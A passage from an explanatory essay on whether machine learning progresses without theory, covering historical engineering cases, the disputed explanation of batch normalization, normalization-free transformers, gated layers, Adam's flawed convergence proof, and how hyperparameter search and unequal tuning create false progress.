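LeCun's best example is the steam engine, which pumped water out of mines for more than a century before Carnot's theory of heat engines. Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* (2021) uses the same example to argue that knowledge can flow "uphill", from practical tinkering to fundamental laws. But Newcomen's engine depended on what scientists had discovered about air pressure in the previous century. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of water condensed it, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston into the resulting vacuum.

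Watt's improvement also came from careful measurement, close to what Rahimi meant by a simple experiment. While repairing a model of Newcomen's engine in the 1760s, he found that it used far more steam than it needed to fill the cylinder. Most of the steam went into reheating metal that the cold water had just cooled. He therefore moved the condensation to a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot. Watt had no general theory of heat engines, but he knew why his change worked.

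Carnot's theory later gave engineers a limit on efficiency that they could not easily have found by tinkering. In modern terms, an engine can turn at most a fraction 1 − (cold temperature ÷ hot temperature) of its heat into work, with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 100 °C and a condenser at 30 °C, the limit is 1 − 303/373, or about 19%. An engineer who knows this can see that polishing the valves will never raise efficiency above that limit, but that using hotter steam might.

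The telescope fits LeCun's claim less well. Harvard Magazine's *Neural-Network Pioneer Yann LeCun on AI and Physics* (2019) describes a lecture in which he said that Galileo used the telescope long before scientists understood optics. Galileo built his first telescope in 1609, and Kepler explained how telescopes work in 1611. Kepler's explanation was incomplete, since nobody had yet published the exact law of refraction, but it allowed him to propose a better design with a different eyepiece, which astronomers later adopted.

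The Wright brothers had no full theory of flight either, but they understood part of it. In early 1903, before designing their propellers, they used wind-tunnel experiments to find out how propellers work. According to McDaniel, in *1903 Wright Propellers*, one of their main conclusions was that a propeller is a wing that moves in a circle and produces lift. They could therefore apply their wing measurements to propellers. French inventors who started at about the same time did less analysis and relied more on trying out complete aircraft, and they took longer to fly. The aeronautical engineer and historian Walter Vincenti saw this difference in method as an important reason. A comparison of two groups can't rule out other reasons, such as skill, but it suggests that partial understanding let the Wrights avoid many failed aircraft.

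In two of LeCun's other examples, a different theory preceded the invention. Radio came before information theory, but James Clerk Maxwell's equations predicted radio waves in the 1860s, two decades before Heinrich Hertz produced them on purpose. The computer came before university departments of computer science, but Alan Turing described a universal computing machine in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one.

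The machine ethicist Thomas Krendl Gilbert made the opposite mistake when he objected, in VentureBeat's *Even OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever calls deep learning alchemy*, that telescopes and steam engines were built on natural science, "so its underlying mechanisms were well understood". That wasn't true for the first century of steam engines. The builders usually had a working knowledge of the few effects that mattered most to them, often from experiment. These cases are therefore good evidence that engineers can do without a complete theory, but much weaker evidence that they can do without understanding.

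### Propellers and supersonic wings

Some trial and error is far more systematic than trying things and keeping the winner. Vincenti's main example was the work of William Durand and Everett Lesley at Stanford University, who tested 125 model propellers in a small wind tunnel between 1916 and 1926. Nineteenth-century engineers had already produced theories of the propeller, but the simplest ignored friction, and none was reliable enough for detailed design. *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection* (Painter, 2023) describes how the two men designed the propellers in families that differed in features such as blade twist. They also varied the air speed and the rotation speed.

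The result was a large catalogue of data that aircraft designers used for many years to match propellers to engines and airframes. The catalogue was useful because it also recorded the propellers that did badly. A designer with a slower engine or a heavier aircraft could look up a different propeller, whereas a single winning design would have been little help. Most benchmark leaderboards, by contrast, show how well the best methods do on one task and give little information about how performance would change with different settings.

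The propeller tests were also proxy experiments, and the engineers used a little theory to scale up the results. Propellers of the same shape behave roughly alike if they advance the same number of diameters per turn. A model 1 metre across, turning 20 times a second in a wind of 20 metres per second, advances one diameter per turn. A 3-metre propeller turning at the same rate has to fly at 60 metres per second to match it. The rule isn't perfect, so Durand and Lesley checked it by flying five full-sized propellers on an aircraft and comparing them with their models (*Comparison of Tests on Airplane Propellers in Flight with Wind Tunnel Model Tests*).

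Theory needs testing too. In *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, Vincenti (2001) describes his test of a wing theory in a supersonic wind tunnel in the late 1940s. Allen Puckett had calculated that a triangular wing would have much less drag if its thickest part, a ridge running across it, were nearer the front. Vincenti's team built one wing with the ridge at 20% of the distance from front to back and another with it at 50%. The first wing had more drag than the second, contrary to Puckett's calculation.

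Puckett's calculation left out friction, so the team suspected friction was the cause. Friction is much lower where air flows smoothly over a surface than where it is turbulent, and turbulent air dries a wet surface faster. To see where the flow was smooth, the team coated the wings with a mixture that was mostly glycerin, ran the tunnel, dusted the wings with talcum powder and blew on them. The powder stuck only where the surface was still wet. The flow had been smooth over about three quarters of the wing with its ridge in the middle, but over only about a quarter of the other wing. Moving the ridge forward reduced the drag from air pressure, as Puckett had predicted, but it also made more of the flow turbulent, and the extra friction cancelled the gain.

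Vincenti's team learned why the theory had failed, so designers knew what to watch for on future wings. A team interested only in which wing performed better would have kept the second one without finding this out. The powder test, which took about a month to develop, is a good example of the experimental rigor that Rahimi and Recht wanted and the time it takes.

### What alchemists did

Rahimi's history was also inaccurate. People were smelting metal and making glass thousands of years before alchemy appeared in Greco-Roman Egypt, so alchemists improved both techniques but did not invent them. Isaac Newton was himself an alchemist and wrote about alchemy at great length, so his scientific work did not end it, contrary to Synced's account.

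Since the 1990s the historians Lawrence Principe and William Newman have argued that most European alchemists did practical laboratory work, and that people drew no clear line between alchemy and chemistry until about 1700. They studied the notebooks of George Starkey, a seventeenth-century alchemist who taught chemistry to Robert Boyle. Starkey weighed his materials, wrote down what he expected to happen, tested it and revised his ideas when he was wrong. Many people have learned instead that alchemy was about perfecting the soul, with the chemistry as an allegory. In his notes *Alchemy*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi recalls being taught this.

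Principe also tried out old recipes. One, for a yellow glass made from antimony ore, kept failing when he used pure modern ingredients. It worked with ore from eastern Europe, the kind the alchemist would have used, because that ore contained a little quartz. The alchemist had a working method but didn't know that it depended on an impurity. Machine learning has similar problems when a result depends on a setting or software detail that nobody thought to report.

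The comparison is also flawed because alchemists had plenty of theory. Many believed that all metals were combinations of two principles, which they called mercury and sulphur. They spent centuries trying to make gold largely because this false theory implied that one metal could be turned into another. Rahimi was complaining about almost the opposite problem, methods that work without an accepted explanation. Alchemists also had no quick, public test of whether a recipe worked, and they often wrote in code to keep their methods secret. By 2017 machine learning researchers had benchmarks, and many published their programs.

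The comparison with alchemy works better as a warning against believing explanations too easily. At the Institute for Advanced Study's 2019 meeting, Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University made a similar complaint, criticising papers that mix fact with speculation and include mathematics that readers are not meant to follow. More theory of that kind would make machine learning more like alchemy, even though it would appear to do the opposite.

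### Proposals for better experiments

In 2018 Rahimi and three Google colleagues, led by D. Sculley, turned the complaint into practical proposals. Their short paper, *Winner's Curse?*, argued that standards of evidence had not kept up with the pace of results, and that this had sometimes slowed real progress. In several areas, older methods had matched or beaten newer ones once researchers tuned them as carefully.

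The title refers to what happens when people pick a winner from noisy results. Suppose two methods are equally good, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point. A team runs the old method once and the new one 20 times, with slightly different settings that don't affect performance, and reports the best score. On average, the new method will appear better by about 1.9 points. If reviewers expect every paper to beat the previous best, the literature will fill up with improvements that are due to chance.

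Sculley and colleagues suggested that authors should:

- tune every method they compare, including the baseline, and report how they did it;
- show results for different parts of the data as well as one overall score;
- remove the parts of a new system one at a time to see which of them matter;
- check that the system behaves sensibly when the inputs change;
- report at least one thing that did not work.

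The practices on this list would make trial and error more reliable without requiring a theory of neural networks. An automated researcher could follow most of them as easily as a person, perhaps more easily, since it has no career that depends on a win. Rahimi's request for experiments that explain a result is harder to meet, because someone has to think of the equivalent of the talcum powder.

The journalist Matthew Hutson brought the dispute to a wider audience with a 2018 report in *Science*. Researchers kept using the word alchemy, though no longer only as an insult. In a talk in May 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, said that his team had not built ChatGPT itself, because "what we build is a process which builds the thing". He compared that process to alchemy and to a refinery, with data as the crude material, and said one could study the mysterious result for years.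 *Is this really science?* (Kolter, 2024), a keynote at a workshop on scientific methods for understanding neural networks, was subtitled "a lukewarm defense of alchemy".

In 2019 LeCun hoped for an equivalent of thermodynamics for learning, and some researchers now think one is emerging. *Quick Paper Review* discusses a 2026 paper that calls it "learning mechanics". The theory is meant to predict the average course of training from a few coarse measurements, much as thermodynamics describes a gas by its temperature and pressure without following every molecule.

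## What it means to understand a method that works

Rahimi and LeCun both valued understanding, but a researcher can understand a method to different degrees. Lawrence Principe's experience with the old recipe for yellow glass illustrates four of them.

| Degree of understanding | Example |
|---|---|
| Knowing that a method works | The alchemist's recipe produces yellow glass. |
| Knowing when it works and how much it helps | It works with ore from eastern Europe and fails with pure ingredients. |
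| Knowing which part causes the gain | The ore contains a little quartz, and the recipe fails without it. |
| Being able to derive the method, or predict its failures, from principles | Quartz is silica, which forms glass easily, so a chemist can predict that a little clean sand will rescue the recipe. |

Whether people have improved AI "without understanding it" depends on which of these someone means. A false explanation can also pass for understanding until somebody tests it, as happened with batch normalization, the neural network component Rahimi had meant to praise in his talk.

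### How batch normalization works

*Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015), a paper from Google, introduced a way to keep the numbers that pass between a network's layers in a standard range. Suppose one unit in a layer outputs 13, 19, 21 and 27 for the four examples in a training batch. Batch normalization subtracts their mean, 20, and divides by their standard deviation, 5, which gives -1.4, -0.2, 0.2 and 1.4. If training then changes the earlier layers so that each original output is doubled and increased by 10, the normalized values stay the same.

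| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs before the adjustment | 13 | 19 | 21 | 27 | 20 | 5 |
| After normalization | −1.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Outputs after the adjustment | 36 | 48 | 52 | 64 | 50 | 10 |
| After normalization | −1.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0 | 1 |

The normalized numbers are the same both times. The network then multiplies them by a parameter γ and adds a parameter β, both learned during training. With γ = 5 and β = 20 it would recover the original 13, 19, 21 and 27, so the network can still do anything it could do without normalization. After training, the network uses averages from the training data instead of the batch, since a user may submit only one picture.

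Ioffe and Szegedy thought batch normalization worked because it kept the inputs to each layer steady. Whenever training changes the early layers, the later ones receive inputs with a different mean and spread, and have to adapt again. They called this internal covariate shift and argued that it slows training. As evidence, they trained a small network to read handwritten digits and plotted the inputs to one typical unit. With batch normalization, the inputs drifted much less and the network was more accurate. But the steadier inputs may not have caused the higher accuracy.

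The evidence that the method worked was much stronger. Their main test used Inception, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories.

| Version | Training steps to reach 72.2% accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| Batch normalization added | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| Also 5 times the step size and other changes | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| Also 30 times the step size and other changes | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

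The paper's best-known claim, 14 times fewer steps, comes from the version with 5 times the step size. Batch normalization alone cut the number of steps by a factor of 2.3. The "other changes" included shuffling the examples more thoroughly and removing dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training. The team made these changes together, so we can't tell from the table how much each contributed. But when they tried 5 times the step size on the original network, its parameters grew until the computer could no longer represent them, so batch normalization did make larger steps possible. *BatchNorm ten years on* (2025), a blog post about a 2025 talk by Ioffe, reports that the method cut training from thirty days to fifteen, and that larger steps then cut it to three.

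Part of the paper's reasoning about step sizes holds whether or not its account of internal covariate shift is right. Doubling all the weights that feed into a unit doubles its outputs, and normalization cancels the doubling. The loss stays the same, but its slope with respect to those weights halves. Weights that have grown too large therefore get smaller updates, which helps limit their further growth.

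### Testing the explanation

Three years later, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested whether steady inputs caused the speed-up in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* They trained one image network without batch normalization, a second with it, and a third with random noise added straight after each normalization. They changed the noise's mean and spread at every training step, deliberately restoring the instability that batch normalization was supposed to remove.

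The noisy network trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalization, and much better than the one without. Yet its layer inputs were less steady than those of the network without batch normalization. If steadier inputs caused the speed-up, the noise should have removed most of that speed-up.

The test may not be conclusive, because the layer after the noise has its own batch normalization, which can cancel part of the noise before it spreads. That may be why the same noise kept the network without batch normalization from training at all.

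A second experiment avoided the problem by measuring the shift differently. For each layer, Santurkar and colleagues calculated the gradient before and after updating the earlier layers. If changing inputs force a layer to adapt, the two gradients should differ, and batch normalization should make them more similar. Instead, it often made them differ more. In a 25-layer linear network, the two gradients were nearly the same without batch normalization and almost unrelated with it, but the network still trained far better with it.

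Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalization works by making the loss smoother, so that its slope changes less from one point to the next. A large step is safe only if the slope stays roughly the same along the way. In the taxi example, the slope changes by 8 for every unit of w, so training diverges at step sizes above 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25. If the slope changed by only 2, any step size below 1 would be safe. In their image network, the gradient changed far less along the direction of a step with batch normalization than without it, by a factor of close to 100 early in training.

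They also proved a limit on how steep the loss can be with respect to a unit's outputs:

(slope with normalization)² ≤ (γ² ÷ σ²) × [(slope without it)² − shift term − stretch term]

σ is the standard deviation of the unit's outputs across the batch, and neither of the subtracted terms can be negative. The shift term comes from moving all the outputs up or down together, and the stretch term from spreading them out or squeezing them together. Normalization cancels both changes, so they no longer affect the loss. Even if γ equals σ, which leaves the scale unchanged, the two terms are still subtracted.

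The proof compares two networks at a single moment, with identical weights but one extra normalization layer in the second. It does not show that a whole network will train faster. *Batch normalization does not improve initialization* (2025) also disputes one of the team's smaller theoretical results, about the starting point of training.

The smoothing explanation has experimental support. If smoothness is what matters, other ways of rescaling the numbers might also work, even if they leave the inputs unsteady. Santurkar and colleagues tried several, such as dividing by the average absolute size of the outputs instead of their standard deviation. All of these methods performed about as well as batch normalization, although the inputs shifted more than in a network with no normalization. The team concluded that the benefits of batch normalization might be "somewhat serendipitous". They thanked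 Rahimi and Recht for comments on a draft, and their noise test is a good example of the simple experiments Rahimi had asked for.

### Normalization in language models

According to *SeeDNorm* (2025), developers seldom use batch normalization in large language models. They prefer layer normalization, which uses the mean and spread of the numbers that represent a single token, so the result doesn't depend on what else is in the batch. Many recent models, including Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, use RMSNorm, a simpler version that divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. For the numbers 1, 1, 3 and 5, the squares average 9, so RMSNorm divides each number by 3.

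Leaving out the mean seems to make little difference. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) compared the two methods in a language model with 64 million parameters, and the losses were within 0.7% of each other. Removing a part and measuring the result showed which part causes the gain.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, went further and removed normalization altogether. LeCun was one of the co-authors. They plotted the inputs and outputs of layer normalization in three trained transformers and found that many of the later layers produced S-shaped curves. Numbers near zero passed through almost in proportion, while extreme ones came out much reduced. The mathematical function tanh has the same shape, so they replaced each normalization layer with:

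output = γ × tanh(αx) + β

The network learns α, γ and β. With α = 0.5, tanh turns 0.2 into 0.10, 2 into 0.76 and 100 into 1.00. The formula treats each number separately and never calculates a mean or a standard deviation.

In Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, trained on 200 billion tokens, the tanh-based replacement for RMSNorm matched RMSNorm's average score on 15 tasks at every size. Zhu and colleagues suspected that shrinking extreme values was the important part. When they removed tanh from two image models and kept the rest of the formula, training collapsed partway through. Other functions that limit extreme values worked, though slightly less well than tanh.

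They knew less about when the replacement would work. The Llama models needed careful tuning of α's starting value. The best values were 0.8 in the attention layers and 0.2 elsewhere for the 7-billion-parameter model, but 0.2 and 0.05 for the 70-billion-parameter model. The team found by experiment that wider models need smaller values. In early tests, the formula also struggled to replace batch normalization in older image networks. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* found that the formula did much better than layer normalization on a million tokens of training text (a loss of 6.8 against 9.4) but worse on 118 million (4.3 against 3.6). With little data, the limit on extreme values kept the model from memorising its examples. But the amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because Zhu and colleagues matched RMSNorm with far more data.

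Later work tried both derivation and search. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) started from the equations of layer normalization and derived a formula that treats extreme values more like layer normalization does. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) studied which properties matter in functions that replace normalization, then searched many candidates and chose one that beat layer normalization, RMSNorm and tanh in tests on images, speech and DNA. The derivation explains why a simple function can replace normalization, but a function that imitates layer normalization more closely doesn't necessarily work better.

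Researchers still do not agree on why normalization helps. Besides smoothing, Zhu and colleagues list explanations based on steadier gradients, less sensitivity to the starting weights and automatic adjustment of the step size. Several of these could be true at once.

### Gated layers and "divine benevolence"

In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, was unusually frank about not having an explanation for his results. He tested changes to the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately between the attention layers. A standard feed-forward layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, applies a function such as one that turns negative numbers into zero, and multiplies by a second table. A gated layer multiplies the input by two tables separately and then multiplies the results together, so one result can scale the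 other. A value of 0 blocks the signal, and a value of 2 doubles it.

A gated layer has three weight matrices instead of two, so Shazeer made each a third smaller to keep the number of parameters the same. He also trained four models of each kind for a shorter time to see how much the results varied by chance.

| Feed-forward layer | Loss after 65,536 steps (standard deviation between runs) | Loss after 524,288 steps |
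|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.997 (0.005) | 1.677 |
| Standard, with a smoother function (GELU) | 1.983 (0.005) | 1.679 |
| Two results multiplied, with no function | 1.960 (0.005) | 1.648 |
| Gated, with GELU | 1.942 (0.004) | 1.633 |
| Gated, with another smooth function (SwiGLU) | 1.944 (0.010) | 1.636 |

By the end of training, changing the activation function alone had not improved the results. Multiplying two results without any activation function gave about two thirds of the improvement of the best gated layer. Shazeer therefore knew that gated layers worked, how much they helped on this task, and that most of the gain came from the multiplication. He did not explain why they worked, and wrote that "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence".

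The result held up elsewhere. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) compared many proposed changes in the same software, and the gated layer with GELU lowered the loss from 1.865 to 1.807. SwiGLU later became a standard choice for open language models.

Six years after Shazeer's paper, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) published an explanation in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*. They studied very wide two-layer networks, whose training behaves much like that of a kernel machine. For n training examples with d input numbers each, they showed that the condition number grows in proportion to n/d in a standard network but only n/d² in a gated one. With a million examples and 100 input numbers, these are 10,000 and 100, leaving out constant factors. A lower condition number means fewer steps, for the same reason as in the example with x and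 y. The theory assumes random inputs and a much simpler network than a transformer, but it fits the team's experiments on larger models, where gating sped up training and had little effect on the gap between training loss and test loss.

Premise 2 of the argument from success without theory is that people improved AI without understanding it. Gated layers are an example of this only if understanding means being able to derive the method from principles. Shazeer had the other three kinds of knowledge, which he got by running experiments and comparing losses. An automated researcher could do the same, so the argument doesn't require anyone to work in complete ignorance.

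### Adam's flawed proof

The 2014 paper that introduced Adam included a proof that, when the loss is shaped like a single bowl, Adam's average loss approaches that of the best fixed parameters. In *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (2018), Reddi, Kale and Kumar found a mistake in the proof. Adam divides its step size by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. The proof assumed that the resulting step size never grows, but it does grow when recent gradients are small.

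Reddi and colleagues gave a simple example of what can go wrong. A model has one parameter, x, which must stay between −1 and 1. The loss is 3x on one batch and −x on each of the next two, and this cycle repeats. The three losses add up to x, so the best value of x is −1. After a few rounds, a version of Adam with β₂ = 0.1 that does not average the gradients themselves settles into the following pattern.

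| Gradient | Running average of squared gradients | Change in x, in multiples of the step size |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.21 | −1.05 |
| −1 | 1.72 | +0.76 |
| −1 | 1.07 | +0.97 |
| Total | | +0.68 |

The large gradient points the right way, but it also raises the running average, so Adam divides it by a larger number. The average has fallen by the time the small gradients arrive. As a result, x moves up each round until it reaches 1, the worst possible value. Plain gradient descent would move x down by one step size per round (−3 + 1 + 1 = −1) until it reached −1.

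People normally set β₂ much higher, which makes Adam average over more past steps. Reddi and colleagues proved that a bad sequence of gradients still exists for any settings in the usual range. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) extended this result to all fixed settings and to newer optimizers such as AdamW and Muon. GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 all trained successfully even though, as Heilman and Mohanty point out, their developers chose settings covered by the earlier result.

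Reddi and colleagues also proposed a repaired optimizer, AMSGrad, which uses the highest value the running average has reached so far. Phuong and Phong then found a problem in the proof for AMSGrad and supplied a new proof in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version* (2019). Heilman and Mohanty report that Adam still seems to be more widely used than AMSGrad. ICLR, the conference where Adam first appeared, gave the Adam paper its test of time award in 2025.

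The corrected theory was still useful. It predicts that Adam can fail when large, informative gradients are rare, a failure researchers had already noticed in some applications, and it gives a reason to set β₂ high. But it doesn't explain why Adam does so well on language models.

### What the wrong explanation cost

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, used the batch normalization and Adam papers as examples of bad habits. They complained that Ioffe and Szegedy had presented speculation as technical fact. The batch normalization paper never specified how to measure internal covariate shift, the change in a layer's inputs, so its explanation was too vague to be clearly true or false. Another paper then called it "well-known" that this shift makes deep networks hard to train. Lipton and Steinhardt also thought the theorem about Adam was perhaps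 unnecessary, since it assumes a loss shaped like a single bowl and the paper was about neural networks, whose loss doesn't have that shape. They admitted to similar faults in their own work.

"Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship" cites the paper that introduced dropout as a good example of keeping speculation separate from evidence. The dropout paper speculates at length about a connection with sexual reproduction, but does so in a section headed "Motivation".

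The mistaken proof probably did little harm, because people mostly chose Adam for its results. The effects of the batch normalization theory are harder to measure. Some researchers designed new methods to reduce internal covariate shift, such as *Normalization Propagation* (2016), which also had a practical benefit: it didn't need batch statistics, so it could handle one example at a time. That work may still have been useful, though its stated target was probably the wrong one.

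Ioffe and Szegedy's reasoning also led them away from a good idea. They considered calculating the mean and spread from a single example but rejected this because it would discard information about the absolute size of the numbers. Layer normalization does nearly what they rejected, and most language models now use it or RMSNorm. The delay was short because other researchers published layer normalization in 2016, but it could have been much longer in a field with fewer people or more expensive experiments.

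Internal covariate shift is still used to explain why batch normalization works, though the evidence for that explanation has not held up. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) treats it as complementary to the smoothing account, but prefers the smoothing account because it is easier to test. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (November 2026), a teaching text, still presents internal covariate shift as the problem that batch and layer normalization solve. Benchmarks did not correct the explanation, because batch normalization gets the same score whatever people believe about why it works.

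A false theory can still lead to useful work. Carnot believed that heat was an indestructible fluid, but his limit on the efficiency of engines survived. Ioffe and Szegedy started from the correct observation that networks train faster when their inputs have a mean of zero and a variance of one, and extended the idea to the inner layers. They were probably wrong about why this would help, but they could find out within weeks whether it did. The alchemists' theory of metals did far more damage because their experiments on gold never produced a success to build on, and they could always blame a failure on the recipe.

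A false theory is more dangerous when researchers use it to decide what not to try. Someone convinced that a network needs inputs with a steady mean and spread would have had little reason to test tanh, and without testing it, they couldn't have learned from the scores that they were wrong.

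## Searching for good settings by brute force

Researchers usually choose hyperparameters by training many models and comparing their scores, but they can't try every combination. Ten hyperparameters with five possible values each give 9,765,625 (5¹⁰) combinations. If each training run took one minute, a single computer would need more than 18 years to test them all. SmolLM3's proxy runs took a day and a half each, and at that speed the search would take about 40,000 years.

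Researchers therefore test a small sample of the combinations. A program can choose the sample, start the runs and pick the best combination. None of these steps requires an understanding of neural networks, so this is one of the easiest parts of machine learning research to automate.

### Grid search and random search

In a grid search, the researcher lists a few values for each hyperparameter, trains a model with every combination, and keeps the combination that scores best on the validation data. Three step sizes and three batch sizes require nine runs. Adding a third hyperparameter with three values raises the total to 27.

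In a random search, the researcher sets a range for each hyperparameter, and a program draws new values from those ranges for each run. For settings such as the step size, the program usually draws evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that as many runs fall between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.01 and 0.1.

In *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, Bergstra and Bengio (2012) explained why random search usually does better than grid search. If the step size matters a great deal and the other setting hardly at all, a grid of nine runs tests only three step sizes, three times each, while nine random runs test nine. Adding hyperparameters increases the waste. If only one of ten hyperparameters mattered, a full grid with five values each would use nearly ten million runs to test five values of it.

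Bergstra and Bengio found that the settings that matter differ from task to task, which makes it hard to know in advance which ones to leave out of a grid. They trained small networks on eight image tasks, such as reading rotated digits and telling tall rectangles from wide ones. On each task, only one to four of the seven settings had much effect. The step size was always one of them, but the others varied. Random searches of eight runs matched or beat grid searches that had averaged 100 runs in an earlier study. When the search also covered ways of preparing the data, random search needed 32 runs to beat the grid consistently, because many of the added options made results worse.

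Random search did less well on deep belief networks, an older type of network that had 32 hyperparameters in these experiments. It did better than experts who combined grid search with their own judgement on one of seven data sets, about as well on four, and worse on two.

### The 60-trial rule

Researchers often use about 60 random trials, for a reason that takes only a little probability. Call the best 5% of settings in the search range "good". One random trial misses them with probability 0.95. The trials are independent, so all 60 miss with probability 0.95⁶⁰, which is about 0.046. The chance that at least one trial is good is therefore:

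1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.954

The number of hyperparameters does not appear in the formula, so 60 trials are enough whether there are two or 200. Landing in the best 1% with the same confidence takes 299 trials.

This rule is limited because a combination in the best 5% may still score much worse than the best one. In the example with ten hyperparameters, the best 5% contains about 488,000 combinations. If a good result requires all ten settings to fall in the right half of their ranges, only one combination in 1,024 is good enough, and 60 trials will find one about 6% of the time. If only two settings matter and each must fall in the right quarter of its range, one combination in 16 is good enough, and 60 trials will find one about 98% of the time. So the rule is most useful when few settings matter, which is also when random search has an advantage over a grid.

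The rule also applies only to settings within the range searched. If the best step size is 0.01 and the search only goes up to 0.001, no number of trials will find it. And since scores vary by chance, the trial with the highest validation score may not have the best settings.

### Using the results of earlier runs

Grid search and random search ignore what earlier runs have shown. Bayesian optimization uses those results to choose the next run:

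1. Train models with a few settings and record their scores.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts the score of any untested setting and how uncertain the prediction is.
3. Choose the setting with the highest expected improvement over the best score so far.
4. Train with that setting, add the result to the record, and return to step 2.

Expected improvement rewards uncertainty as well as a good prediction. Suppose the lowest loss so far is 2.0. Setting A will almost certainly give 1.95, an expected improvement of 0.05. Setting B is equally likely to give 1.7 or 2.5. Its average of 2.1 is worse than the current best, but the search can discard a bad result, so B's expected improvement is half of 0.3, or 0.15, and the program tries B. *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, an earlier paper by Bergstra and colleagues, found random search unreliable for deep belief networks and got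 significantly better results on the hardest tasks with methods of this kind.

Successive halving saves time by stopping bad runs early. In *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015), the program trains every candidate briefly, discards the worse half, trains the rest for longer, and repeats until one is left. With 16 candidates and a budget of 64 units of training, it works as follows.

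| Round | Candidates | Extra training for each | Total training for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 15 |

Training all 16 candidates for 15 units would have cost 240. The method fails when a slow starter would have finished first.

### How unequal tuning creates false progress

A team with a new method has a strong incentive to tune it well, but may copy the settings for the old method from an earlier paper. Suppose the old method scores 70 with those settings and would score 75 after careful tuning, while the new one scores 74. The team will report a gain of 4 points for a method that is 1 point worse. Repeating the runs would reproduce this false gain, whereas it would expose the winner's curse that Sculley and colleagues described, which comes from chance.

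Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, looked for this problem in the language models of the time. They compared three architectures. The LSTM, from 1997, reads text one word at a time and keeps a running memory. The recurrent highway network was a newer human design, and NAS was the best design found by an automated search through thousands of candidates. They tuned all three with Bayesian optimization and gave each the same number of parameters. They measured perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. A perplexity of 60 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words.

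| Architecture | Published perplexity (24–28 million parameters) | After equal tuning (24 million parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM, the oldest design, went from last place to first. It also beat a published NAS model with 54 million parameters, which had scored 62.4. Melis and colleagues estimated that a gap of 1.0 was too large to be chance. The LSTM won again on a second collection of text and roughly tied with the highway network on a third. The researchers could not rule out that their set-up favoured LSTMs, but they thought it more likely that the highway network's inventors had already tuned it well, which left less to gain.

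The search took about 1,500 runs for one LSTM with six important settings. A grid with five values for each would have needed 5⁶, or 15,625. (The paper says nearly 8,000, because it calculates 6⁵ instead.)

In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) did the same for generative adversarial networks (GANs), then the leading image generators. A GAN trains two networks against each other. One produces images, and the other learns to tell them from real ones. They gave seven versions of the method the same architecture and tried 100 random settings for each version on each of four data sets. For each version and data set, they then retrained the best setting 50 times with different seeds. Repeating the study on a single GPU would take nearly seven years. The scores below measure the distance between generated and real images, so lower is better.

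| Version | Handwritten digits | Clothing | Small photographs | Celebrity faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (non-saturating) GAN | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| WGAN | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| WGAN with gradient penalty | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |

The version with a gradient penalty was easily the best of the seven on faces and the worst on digits. A bad version with a large tuning budget could also beat a good one with a small budget. Lucic and colleagues concluded that no version consistently beat the original. That seems to slightly understate WGAN's results, since it matched the original on digits and did better on the other three data sets, though another draw of 100 settings might have changed the order.

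### Adam's forgotten setting

Optimizers were an even clearer case. In 2017 a group that included Ben Recht and Nati Srebro (one of Rahimi's "rigor police") reported that Adam produced less accurate models than simpler optimizers. In *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (2019), Choi, Shallue and colleagues suspected that inadequate tuning explained the result, because Adam can imitate one of those simpler optimizers and so should do at least as well when properly tuned.

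That optimizer is momentum, which is gradient descent that also carries over part of its previous step. Adam differs mainly in dividing each parameter's step by the root of its average squared gradient, plus a small number called ε that prevents division by zero. If that root is 0.1 for one parameter and 2 for another, Adam divides their steps by about 0.1 and 2 when ε has its usual value of 0.00000001. With ε at 1,000, it divides them by 1,000.1 and 1,002, which are almost equal. A larger step size cancels the division, leaving momentum. So Adam can't do worse than momentum if someone tunes it well enough.

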